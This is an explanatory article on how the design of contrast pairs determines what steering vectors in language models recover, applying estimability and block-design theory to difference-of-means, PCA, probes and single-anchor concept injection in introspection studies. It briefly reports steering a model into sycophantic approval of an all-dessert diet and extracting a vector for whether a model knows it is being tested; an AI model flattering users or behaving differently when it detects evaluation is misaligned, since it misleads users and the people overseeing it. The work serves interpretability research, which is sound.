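# How the Structure of Contrast Pairs Decides What a Steering Vector Recovers

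## Steering vectors, contrast pairs and the three ways to extract a direction

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the internal state of a language model to push its output towards a concept, such as politeness, refusal or positive sentiment. They usually compute it from contrast pairs. Each pair has a positive prompt that shows the concept and a negative prompt that lacks it or shows its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and subtracts one internal state from the other. This removes what the two prompts have in common and leaves all their differences, including any that are unrelated to the concept. The vector therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researcher pairs together.

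### Activations and steering

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector with several thousand entries. Each vector then passes through a few dozen layers in order. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the same and earlier positions and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position.

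Steering replaces the activation h with h + αu, where u is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. The model's weights don't change, but the later layers compute from a shifted input. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) gives an early demonstration. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added twice a "sycophancy" vector at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted the same amount.

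One reason to look for such vectors is to control a model with little compute. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answer varied from sample to sample, but only by 2 to 5 points where the model repeated the same wrong answer. Another reason is to read a model's state. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) averaged activation differences over contrastive prompts to get a vector for whether a model is in a test or in real use. The accuracy of such a reading depends on the vector, which may capture the prompts' appearance if the test prompts also look different on the page.

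### The linear assumption

The search for a single vector rests on an assumption: changing the concept, and nothing else, shifts the activation by roughly the same vector in every context. In symbols, for every context c,

h(c, concept present) = h(c, concept absent) + v.

If such a common v exists, it is the concept direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes this additive form from a weaker, directional one, in which the shift always points the same way but may vary in length. The weaker form is enough for averaging to recover the direction. If the shift in context c is a(c)·v, the average shift is v multiplied by the average of a(c), which lies along v unless the values of a(c) average to zero.

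The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The survey also lists concepts that language models represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven daily steps add up to zero, so no single vector means "one day later". Lee and colleagues conclude that linearity should be tested separately for each model, layer, concept and dataset. They find that a large share of papers invoke it only to justify their linear tools.

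In practice, the assumption tends to hold to varying degrees. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for 36 behaviours and measured how closely the differences from individual pairs agreed in direction. The better they agreed, the more reliably the averaged vector steered. A concept can also be present in the activations in a form that difference-of-means misses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes this as nonlinear encoding. The algebra for what a set of pairs recovers therefore applies only if there is a v to find.

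### Three recipes on the same six prompts

This example uses three sentiment pairs. The first is "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was awful", and the other two replace the soup with a film and a hotel. The activations below are invented and have only two entries each, so that readers can check every step by hand. Changing the sentiment adds v = (2, 0). Changing the topic shifts both entries, and the second entry also varies slightly within pairs for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

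| Context | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| film | (4, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |
| hotel | (5, 7) | (3, 8) | (2, −1) |

**Difference-of-means.** This recipe takes the mean positive activation minus the mean negative activation:

Δ = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

Here the difference of means is (4, 4) − (2, 4) = (2, 0), which equals v. Averaging the three differences in the last column cancels the wobbles of +1, 0 and −1 and gives the same answer, because a mean of differences is a difference of means.

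Panickssery and colleagues made this recipe standard under the name contrastive activation addition. Their prompts were two-option questions with an answer letter at the end. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. The researchers subtracted the activations at that letter. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the technique to a network that simulates particle collisions, calls difference-of-means the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. It also notes a weakness of the method, that large responses in single pairs can cancel in the mean, as they do on a small scale in the second entry here.

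Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that Δ minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative h⁻ + u and its positive partner h⁺ among all fixed vectors u. If d = h⁺ − h⁻ is the difference in a pair, the average of ‖d − u‖² equals the average of ‖d − Δ‖² plus ‖Δ − u‖², and only the last term depends on u. The theorem holds for any pairs, including pairs in which the positive prompt is always longer than the negative, so it does not establish that Δ is the concept.

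**PCA of differences.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors spreads most. Applied to the differences dᵢ, it returns the unit vector u that makes the sum of the squares (u·dᵢ)² as large as possible. For u = (a, b), the three differences give

(2a + b)² + (2a)² + (2a − b)² = 12a² + 2b²,

which is largest at u = (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The direction is right, but the length is always one and the sign is arbitrary, so labels have to settle which end is positive. The result also depends on centring: had the software subtracted the mean difference first, only 2b² would remain and the answer would be (0, 1), at right angles to v.

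The recipe comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, though their version differs from the plain one in ways that matter later. They scaled each difference to unit length. For what they call functions, such as honesty, they compared the same text under two instructions, for instance to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They then flipped the sign of every second difference. For concepts, such as truthfulness, they paired prompts at random by default and used labels only at the end, to choose the direction's sign.

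**Probe weights.** A probe is a linear classifier. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of h and converts it into a probability that the prompt is positive:

p(positive) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the weight vector w then serves as the direction. Nothing gets subtracted, and the standard recipe makes no use of which positive belongs with which negative. It needs only the six activations and their labels.

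A straight line can separate the two classes in the example perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker note that in such cases a logistic-regression probe tends towards the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty on its weights goes to zero. For these six points, that boundary gives w proportional to (4, −1). The positive prompts then score 11, 12 and 13, and the negatives all score 4. Δ uses only the first entry, so it can't separate the positive soup review from the negative hotel review, which both have a 3 there. The probe therefore classifies better than the true concept direction, even though it points about 14 degrees away from it. Covariance within each class tilts the probe, giving it a negative second weight that offsets the effect of topic.

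Researchers usually trace the use of probe weights as a steering direction to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each attention head (a component within a layer) to tell true answers from false ones, and described the normalised weights as a "truthful direction". But they also tried the difference of means, found that it steered better, and used it by default in their other experiments. Later comparisons, including Im and Li's, still call the probe-weight method Inference-Time Intervention.

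### Changing behaviour, classifying, and being the concept direction

After extracting a vector, a researcher can test whether adding it changes what the model writes, whether scoring activations with it separates positive from negative prompts, or whether it points along v. These tests can give different results. Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for conflating the claim that a linear classifier can decode a feature from the activations with the claim that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

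In direct measurements, the direction that best classifies a concept usually differs from the one that best steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions from a classifier's direction to the mean difference, and tested each at both jobs while holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best classifying directions did. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores the two abilities separately for the same reason. Difference-of-means was among the best methods it tested for detecting concepts, but plain prompting beat every vector method at steering.

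If a vector changes behaviour as intended, that is evidence that it is useful. Im and Li compared the recipes on seven multiple-choice behaviours in a Llama chat model, and Δ raised the probability of the target answer the most on all seven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the average probability was 86% with Δ, 79% with probe weights and 64% with PCA. But Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue from the first-order effect of steering that many vectors can change behaviour in the same way. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in h into a change in the model's output. If Jz = 0 for some vector z, then u and u + z have the same first-order effect on the output, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them.

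Their experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Across five traits and two models, the mean-difference and PCA vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite), yet their effects on the output differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. That difference would also be small if neither vector had changed the output much.

Δ can pass both practical tests and still contain more than the concept. Suppose every positive review in the example also ended in an exclamation mark, and the mark added a vector e. Then every difference would contain v + e, and so would Δ. Adding Δ could well make the model more positive, and so could scoring with Δ sort new reviews written in the same way. More reviews of this kind would give a more precise estimate of v + e without separating v from e. The exclamation mark is a nuisance factor,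 meaning anything that changes activations other than the concept itself.

Subtracting within a pair cancels the question, which both prompts share, but not the answer letter, which differs within every pair. Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that with the question held constant, the subtraction would cancel other confounding variables, but they also observed that activations always separate by letter. If the target behaviour were behind "A" in every question, Δ would contain the difference between "A" and "B" along with the behaviour. Whether the vector points along v therefore depends first on how the prompts are arranged, and only then on the recipe.

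### Four ways to arrange the pairs

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, treats an activation as the sum of an item effect, an option effect and noise. Subtracting one activation from another for the same item therefore removes the item effect. In the reviews, the item is the topic and the option is the sentiment. Contrast-pair designs differ in which effects the subtraction removes.

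- A fixed-anchor design pairs one positive prompt, the anchor, with many different negatives.
- A matched-pair design gives each positive a negative that shares its context, as the soup, film and hotel reviews do.
- An all-pairs design pairs every positive with every negative, so that three of each make nine pairs.
- A factorial design combines every level of the concept with every level of the other factors, for example both sentiments with all three topics, each with and without the exclamation mark.

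## Writing the pairs as an experimental design

If every positive review ends in an exclamation mark, the reviews can't separate v from e. Statisticians met the same problem in farm and hospital experiments. They write down which factors each observation combines, then use linear algebra to find which effects the observations can separate. The theorems come from statistics texts. Their application to prompts, including all the examples with activations, is short algebra and not a published finding.

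### From prompts to a matrix

The researcher starts by listing every factor that varies across the prompts and could change the activation, such as the concept, the topic, the length and the answer letter. Each prompt then becomes a row of numbers. The row begins with a 1 for the baseline that all prompts share. A factor with two levels gets one column, with a 1 for one level and a 0 for the other. A factor with k levels gets k − 1 columns, because one level serves as the baseline. For the six reviews, with a negative soup review as the baseline, the rows are:

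| Prompt | Baseline | Positive | Film | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup, positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| soup, negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film, positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| film, negative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| hotel, positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hotel, negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers form the design matrix X. Stacking the activations in the same order, one prompt per row, gives a second matrix H, and the model is

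H = XB + E.

Each row of B corresponds to a column of X and has the same length as an activation. The first row is the expected activation of a negative soup review, the second is the sentiment effect v, and the last two are the shifts from soup to film and from soup to hotel.

E is the remainder, which comes from details of wording that the listed factors leave out. It is not measurement error in the usual sense, because running the same prompt twice gives the same activation. The theory requires E to average to zero over the prompts that could have filled a given row.

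Least squares chooses the B that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of E. For the reviews, it gives a baseline of (1, 0.5), a sentiment effect of (2, 0), a film effect of (1, 3.5) and a hotel effect of (2, 7). The baseline, sentiment and hotel effects add up to (5, 7.5). The positive hotel review has the activation (5, 7), so its row of E is (0, −0.5).

Textbook theory for one number per observation mostly carries over to activations with thousands of entries, because each column of H is an ordinary regression on the same X. Hedayat (1977) points out in *On Scheffé's S-Method* that whether the data can recover an effect depends only on X. The answer is therefore the same for every activation entry, layer and model, and a researcher can work it out before running any model. Hedayat advises experimenters to decide first which effects they want and then choose an X that makes them recoverable.

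### Contrasts and estimability

In statistics, a contrast is a weighted sum of means whose weights add up to zero. Difference-of-means is a simple case, with a weight of 1 on the positive mean and −1 on the negative mean. The baseline cancels in every contrast of prompts because each prompt contains it once, but other effects may not.

To see which do, let t be a list of weights, one for each prompt. The weighted sum of the activations is

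tᵀH = tᵀXB + tᵀE,

and the last term averages to zero. On average, then, weighting the prompts by t gives a sum of the effects weighted by tᵀX. For Δ these weights are easy to find: each column of X contributes its mean among the positives minus its mean among the negatives. In the reviews, the "Film" column averages 1/3 in both classes and drops out. The "Positive" column averages 1 among the positives and 0 among the negatives, so v enters Δ once.

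Researchers usually face the reverse problem of whether any weighting of the prompts would give a chosen effect. That effect is a combination of the rows of B, written λᵀB, where λ has one number for each row. For sentiment alone, λ = (0, 1, 0, 0). In *Linear Models*, Searle (1971) calls such a combination estimable if it equals some weighted sum of the expected observations whatever the true effects are. This holds exactly when λ lies in the row space of X, meaning that λ is a weighted sum of the rows of X.

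To prove this, first suppose λᵀ = tᵀX for some t. Then tᵀH averages to tᵀXB = λᵀB, so the weights t recover the combination without bias. Conversely, if some weights t recover it without bias for every B, then tᵀXB = λᵀB for every B, so tᵀX = λᵀ.

Subtracting the row for the negative soup review from the row for the positive one gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so a single pair is enough to make sentiment estimable. Many other weightings of the rows give the same λ. Searle notes that estimability requires only that one such weighting exist, and proves that least squares gives the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance when the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

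If λ lies outside the row space of X, the activations put no limit on the wanted effect, λᵀB. In that case, there is a list of numbers z with Xz = 0 but λᵀz ≠ 0. For any vector w, adding z₁w to the first row of B, z₂w to the second, and so on leaves XB and the expected activations unchanged but changes λᵀB by (λᵀz)w. Since w can be any vector, so can this change. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about behavioural tests has the same form, with the matrix J in place of X.

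### A design that confuses tone with length

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for formal tone and uses long business letters as positives and short text messages as negatives. Let f be the effect of formal tone and ℓ the effect of length. The activations below are invented and omit the leftover term to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Prompt | Baseline | Formal | Long | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
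| letter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| letter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| text message 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| text message 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The "Formal" and "Long" columns are identical. Any weighted sum of the rows has the form

a(1, 1, 1) + c(1, 0, 0) = (a + c, a, a),

and its last two entries always match. Formal tone alone needs λ = (0, 1, 0), which no choice of a and c can produce. The choice a = 1, c = −1 gives (0, 1, 1), so f + ℓ is estimable, and its value is Δ = (2, 3). In the language of experimental design, the two effects are completely aliased. The activations fit f = (2, 0) with ℓ = (0, 3), but they fit f = (0, 3) with ℓ = (2, 0) just as well, and even f = (−5, 1) with ℓ = (7, 2).

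For larger designs, the researcher can use a rank test instead of this inspection. The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of its rows that are linearly independent. The researcher computes the rank of X, adds λ as an extra row, and computes the rank again. The effect is estimable if the rank stays the same, because λ is then a weighted sum of the existing rows, and not estimable if the rank goes up. Here X has rank 2, and adding (0, 1, 0) raises it to 3. Searle shows that the rank is also the number of independent combinations that a design can estimate. This design can estimate two, the baseline and f + ℓ. Alalouf and Styan (1979), in *Characterizations of Estimability in the General Linear Model*, define estimability for several combinations at once and give conditions for it that include equalities between ranks.

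Ten thousand more letters and text messages would only repeat rows already in X, so the rank would still be 2. Even with real, noisy activations, the two halves of such a large set would give nearly the same Δ. A researcher could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the vector represents formality.

Adding one short formal note, with the row (1, 1, 0) and the activation (3, 1), raises the rank of X to 3, which even ten thousand more prompts of the existing kinds would not do. Adding λ = (0, 1, 0) as a further row no longer changes the rank. Subtracting a text message's activation from the note's gives f = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and subtracting the note's from a letter's gives ℓ = (3, 4) − (3, 1) = (0, 3).

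The default recipe of subtracting the class means still mixes some length into the vector. With the note among the positives, their mean is (3, 3), so Δ = (2, 2). This equals f + ⅔ℓ, as expected from the column means, since two of the three positives are long and none of the negatives are. An effect is estimable if some weighting of the examples recovers it. Here, f is recovered by putting 1 on the note, −½ on each text message and 0 on the letters. Fitting the regression gives these weights automatically.

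### What software returns when the test fails

Regression software may produce a formality vector even from the original four prompts, but the result can differ from the true effect, (2, 0). A routine that drops redundant columns might drop "Long" and attribute all of (2, 3) to formality. Many routines instead return the smallest solution, which splits the sum evenly and gives (1, 1.5) for each effect.

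Estimable combinations, such as the difference between two groups, have the same value whichever solution the software arbitrarily uses. Searle illustrates this with three groups whose means are 100, 86 and 32. One solution sets the baseline to 0 and the group effects to 100, 86 and 32, while another sets the baseline to 32 and the effects to 68, 54 and 0. The individual effects differ, but both solutions put the first group 14 above the second.

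Searle turns this into a test that needs no search for t, and the manual for the statistics package SAS gives it too: λᵀB is estimable exactly when

λᵀ(XᵀX)⁻XᵀX = λᵀ,

where (XᵀX)⁻ is a generalized inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when XᵀX has none. For the four prompts, the standard choice (the Moore–Penrose inverse) turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, ½, ½). Formality therefore fails, and the result also shows where the smallest solution comes from, since half of f plus half of ℓ is (1, 1.5).

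A design matrix with low rank can still let a researcher estimate the contrast they want. *Analysis of Variance Models*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, gives an example with six observations in two groups of three, with one column for the baseline and one for each group. The baseline column is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2 and none of the three parameters is estimable. The difference between the groups is still estimable, because subtracting a row of the second group from a row of the first gives (0, 1, −1). The same thing happens when a researcher uses a baseline column and one column each for positive and negative prompts. The researcher should therefore apply the rank test to the particular λ they want, not to the matrix as a whole.

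### Aliasing without identical columns

Checking for matching columns, or for high correlations between pairs of columns, can miss a rank failure. SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* gives a regression in which the third variable is twice the first plus three times the second. The third column adds nothing to the rank, even though no two of the columns need look alike.

Prompt sets assembled from several datasets can have this flaw. Suppose the positives come from datasets A and B and the negatives from dataset C. With C as the baseline, the concept column equals the sum of the A and B columns, so the concept is completely aliased with the source of the data, even though neither dataset column alone matches the concept column. The researcher can still estimate how A differs from B.

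Searle describes a pencil-and-paper test for two factors whose effects add. It uses a table with a row for each level of one factor and a column for each level of the other, and a mark in each cell that has data. Each move goes from one marked cell to another in the same row or column. If a series of moves can reach every marked cell from any other, the data are connected, and every difference between two levels of the same factor is estimable. Otherwise the data fall into separate sets, and each set beyond the first lowers the rank by one. In one of Searle's examples, six marked cells in a three-by-four table form two sets, so the rank is 5 instead of 6.

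In a table with the concept as rows and the datasets as columns, the marked cells are positive–A, positive–B and negative–C. The first two share a row, but the third shares no row or column with either. Adding a few negatives from dataset A would connect all three, because negative–A shares a column with positive–A and a row with negative–C.

### Pairs as the edges of a graph

All the tests so far use individual activations. PCA of differences uses only the difference within each pair, and so does difference-of-means when the researcher averages those differences. Subtraction removes any factor that never varies within a pair, so the researcher doesn't have to list every shared context as a factor, but the information about those factors is lost.

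Bailey and Cameron (2011) study experiments of this kind in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*. They call the things they compare treatments, and group the observations into blocks, such as fields or hospitals, each with its own unknown effect. An observation is the sum of a treatment effect, a block effect and noise. For contrast pairs, each pair is a block of size two, and each treatment is a cell, meaning one combination of factor levels, such as formal and long.

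This gives a simple picture. Draw a point for each cell and, for each pair of prompts, a line (an edge) between the two cells it compares. From differences alone, a researcher can compare two cells only if a path of edges joins them. Suppose some pairs compare cell a with cell b and others compare b with c. Adding the two differences gives

(a − b) + (b − c) = a − c,

and a longer path works in the same way. If no path joins two cells, add any vector w to every cell in the first one's connected group. Each pair lies wholly inside or wholly outside that group, so no within-pair difference changes, but the comparison between the two cells changes by w.

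Tone and length give four cells:

| Pairs in the design | Connected groups of cells | What the differences can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| formal-long with casual-short | one group of two, and two cells without any pair | tone and length together |
| formal-long with casual-long, and formal-short with casual-short | two groups of two | tone at each length |
| the same, plus formal-long with formal-short | one group of four | every comparison between cells |

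The second design isn't connected, but it suits a researcher who wants only a formality vector, because both of its comparisons change the tone and hold the length constant. The sentiment reviews have the same structure, with soup, film and hotel as three separate groups. In Hedayat's terminology, such a design can still be connected *for* a particular combination of effects, which means that combination is estimable. A contrast between cells is estimable exactly when its weights add up to zero within each connected group.

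Bailey and Cameron prove the general result with a matrix called the Laplacian, L. Its diagonal entry for a cell is the number of edges at that cell, and the entry for two different cells is minus the number of edges between them. For any list x with one number for each cell,

xᵀLx = the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges.

This sum is zero only if x has the same value at both ends of every edge, which makes x constant within each connected group. L therefore has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups, so a few lines of code can check a design with hundreds of cells.

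If a path connects two cells, they can be compared, but the comparison may not isolate the concept. In the table's first design, an edge joins the two cells directly, and the difference between them still contains both tone and length.

### What estimability leaves open

The rank test covers only the factors in X. Suppose the letters and the short formal note all open with a greeting, the text messages do not, and the researcher never lists greetings as a factor. The matrix has full rank and formality passes the test, but the estimate is f plus the effect of a greeting. Adding a "Greeting" column would expose the problem, since it would match the "Formal" column.

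A researcher also cannot list every factor. The rank of X cannot exceed the number of prompts, so if X has more columns than prompts, some effects cannot be estimated. The researcher therefore has to judge which factors the model responds to, and any conclusion that an effect is estimable is only as reliable as that judgement.

The model also assumes that effects add. With the letters, the text messages and the note, the estimate of f is the effect of formal tone on short prompts. If effects add, tone has the same effect on long prompts, so a long casual message should have the activation (1, 1) + (0, 3) = (1, 4). The design has no such message, so it can't test this assumption. If tone and length interact, so that formality shifts long prompts in a different direction, f describes the effect of formality only on short prompts.

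Additivity can also make up for a missing path. Suppose some pairs compare formal-long with casual-short and others compare formal-short with casual-long. No path of pairs connects formal-long to casual-long, but if the effects of tone (f) and length (ℓ) are additive, the two differences are f + ℓ and f − ℓ, and half their sum is f. Without additivity, half the sum is the average effect of tone over the two lengths, and the pairs don't determine the effect at either length alone.

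An estimable effect has an unbiased estimate, but that estimate can still be very imprecise. Let σ² be the variance of one entry of E. In the five-prompt design, f is the note's activation minus the mean activation of the two text messages, so its variance in that entry is (1 + ½)σ². Adding a million text messages would reduce this only to about σ², and adding letters would not reduce it at all. Adding ten more short formal notes would reduce it to (1/11 + ½)σ², or about 0.59σ².

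For paired data, Bailey and Cameron calculate precision by treating the graph as an electrical circuit in which every pair is a one-ohm resistor. The variance of a comparison between two cells is 2σ² times the resistance between them. One direct pair gives 2σ², and n direct pairs, like resistors in parallel, give 2σ²/n. A path through one intermediate cell has twice the resistance of a direct pair and gives 4σ². A design that depends on one long chain of pairs can therefore be connected but of little practical use. Discarding one bad pair may also break the chain.

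Bailey and Cameron rank the designs with eight cells and twelve pairs, in which every cell appears in three pairs, by the average variance of all comparisons between cells. The best design joins the cells in a ring and also joins each cell to the one opposite. The second best is the graph of a cube, and they consider the two equally good in practice. The cube can represent prompts that vary in tone, length and topic, with two levels of each. The eight combinations are its corners, and each of its twelve edges is a pair that differs in exactly one factor.

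This ranking gives all comparisons equal importance, but a researcher who wants a steering vector usually cares about only one. Four of the cube's twelve edges change the tone, so in the additive model the variance of the estimate of f, the formality vector, is 2σ²/4 = σ²/2. If all twelve pairs changed only the tone, three for each combination of length and topic, the variance would be 2σ²/12 = σ²/6, a third as large. However, the graph would split into four separate groups, and the differences would contain no information about length or topic.

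## One fixed prompt against many baselines

In the fixed-anchor design, extra negatives can't make up for an error in the anchor, the single positive prompt. The formality example with only one short formal note has the same weakness. But the design lets a researcher get a vector for almost any word by running one new prompt.

### Lindsey's recipe

The design is best known from experiments on introspection, which test whether a language model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Some vectors came from single contrast pairs, such as a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Controlled pairs like these are hard to write for many concepts, so Lindsey used one template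 for the main experiments.

For the word "bread", the user's message is "Tell me about bread." Lindsey recorded the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The same prompt with 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "gondolas" and "patience", gave an average to subtract:

u(bread) = h(bread) − mean of h(baseline words).

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words this way. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials.

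Later studies changed most parts of the recipe. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) subtracted the mean of 152 neutral words, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used 50. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) put the word after "Here is a word:", averaged over the word's own tokens and used 99 baseline words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) subtracted the mean over all eligible words in an English vocabulary.

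### What the subtraction recovers

Suppose that the parts of an activation add up as follows:

h(anchor) = k + c + p,
h(baseline word j) = k + gⱼ.

Here k is what all prompts with this wording share, c is the concept, p is everything else peculiar to the anchor, and gⱼ is everything peculiar to baseline word j. Writing ḡ for the average of the gⱼ, the difference of means is

u = c + p − ḡ.

The shared part k cancels. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) subtracted a baseline in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* because the shared part otherwise dominates the cosine similarity between any two words. But p stays in the vector at full size. In the design matrix, the concept column has a 1 for the anchor and a 0 for every baseline, so a column marking "this particular prompt" would be identical to it. The concept is therefore completely aliased with whatever else is unusual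 about the anchor.

The vector u(bread) might capture the word's frequency, its slang meaning of money, or the model's preparation to write about baking. It can also capture grammatical number. About two thirds of the entries on Lindsey's baseline list are plural, while "bread" is singular. If plurals shift the activation by a vector q, then u(bread) contains about −⅔q, and u(trumpets) contains about +⅓q. Wybitul and colleagues reused the list with every word in the singular, which would remove this difference for singular targets.

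More baselines make ḡ more precise but do nothing to p. To see how much this matters, suppose the concept component has length 4 and the anchor's peculiarity has length 2, at right angles to it. If ḡ averages to zero and the researcher knows it exactly, the cosine similarity between u and the concept is

4 / √(4² + 2²) = 0.894,

an angle of about 27 degrees. With m baselines, ḡ also has a sampling error. If a single baseline word typically deviates by 3, the mean of m words deviates by about 3/√m. Taking that error to be at right angles to the other two components gives the middle column below.

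| Baseline words | Cosine with one anchor wording | Cosine with 16 anchor wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 | 0.992 |

Increasing the number of baselines from 1 to 100 helps a lot, but increasing it further to 10,000 hardly matters. The differences all contain the same anchor activation, so they are not independent measurements of the concept. Two vectors computed from separate halves of the baselines can therefore agree almost perfectly and still share the same error. Centred PCA would remove the anchor activation, and therefore the concept.

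### Rewording the anchor

The last column shows what happens when the researcher writes the anchor in 16 ways and averages. If the 16 peculiarities are unrelated and each has length 2, their average typically has length 2/√16 = 0.5. With the baseline mean known exactly, the cosine rises to

4 / √(4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.992,

and the angle falls to about 7 degrees. Each wording needs its own baselines. If the researcher subtracts the mean for "Tell me about desks" and similar prompts from "Write a poem about bread", the difference between asking for information and asking for a poem stays in the vector.

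Sixteen close paraphrases would help less. If their peculiarities have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, 16 wordings reach only 0.940, and adding more can't raise that above 0.943. If every wording contains "bread", the average also keeps the effects of the word's frequency and slang meaning. To reduce those effects, some anchors have to describe bread without naming it.

There is evidence that wording can matter this much, though it comes from matched pairs. Braun trained vectors on the same questions with seven types of prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, while vectors from repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples within one type had cosines above 0.99. Some of that gap may come from where the activations were read, which was after the answer in prompts that already included one and before it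 in the others. Despite the low cosines, the vectors had similar average effects on the model's answers.

### Bread as opposed to what?

The other term in u is ḡ, the average content of the baseline words. With enough words, its sampling error disappears, but its value still depends on which kinds of words the researcher chose. In this invented example, "bread" has the activation (5, 3) and "milk" has (4, 4).

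| Baseline set | Baseline mean | Bread vector | Milk vector | Bread minus milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general nouns | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| foods | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

Changing the baseline set shifts both vectors by the same amount, (−3, −2), so the difference between them stays the same, but their directions change. With general nouns as the baseline, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.95 because both contain what foods have in common. With other foods as the baseline, that shared part cancels and the cosine is 0. The bread vector means "bread rather than a typical noun" in the first row and "bread rather than a typical food" in the second.

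Neither vector is the true direction of bread, because each depends on the baseline set used to compute it. That set is an arbitrary choice of zero, and as with Searle's three groups, only the differences are independent of it. Whether the vectors for two concepts are similar or at right angles therefore depends partly on the baseline. Even the difference between two vectors depends on the baseline if the researcher first scales each one to unit length, as Rubin and colleagues did.

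*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compared each of three fixed targets, including positive sentiment, with three different references in five models. It measured how well one mean direction, or a description with ten axes, could reconstruct each contrast. The ten axes did better in 44 of the 45 combinations, but the effect of changing the reference differed from model to model. A baseline set that works well in one model may therefore need to be checked again in another.

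### Would another list give the same result?

Suppose a model reports an injected thought about bread when the vector is computed against Lindsey's 100 baseline words, but not when it is computed against 100 other words. Then the report depends partly on the list, and bread is not the only thing steering the model. Even if the model reports bread with many different lists, the report could depend on something the lists have in common, such as consisting of English nouns.

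Lists drawn at random from the same population have more similar means as they get longer. In the running example, where single words deviate by about 3, the means of two random lists of 100 words typically differ by 3√(2/100), or about 0.42. If changing the list shifts a vector u by a shorter vector s, u turns by at most the angle whose sine is ‖s‖/‖u‖. For a vector of length 4.47 and a shift of 0.42, the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least 0.995. Small errors in a list matter even less. For example, "Butterflies" appears twice on Lindsey's list, which moves the mean by a hundredth of that word's deviation.

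But lists from different populations converge on different means. Ten thousand foods would still average near (4, 3), and ten thousand general nouns near (1, 1). The whole-vocabulary baseline in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* almost eliminates the sampling error and is easy to reproduce, but it still measures only how this word differs from the average entry in an English word list. A larger list also doesn't remove the anchor's peculiarity.

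Comparing the published studies can't show how much the baseline list affects introspection, because they also changed the model or the prompt. The nearest evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injected vectors and then tested them on vectors from other extraction methods, scaled to the same length. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to the training vectors were detected 64% to 96% of the time, and those at 0.29 or below at most 9% of the time. These models would therefore probably still detect the vectors if a new baseline list changed their direction only slightly. It is not known whether the same holds for models without this training.

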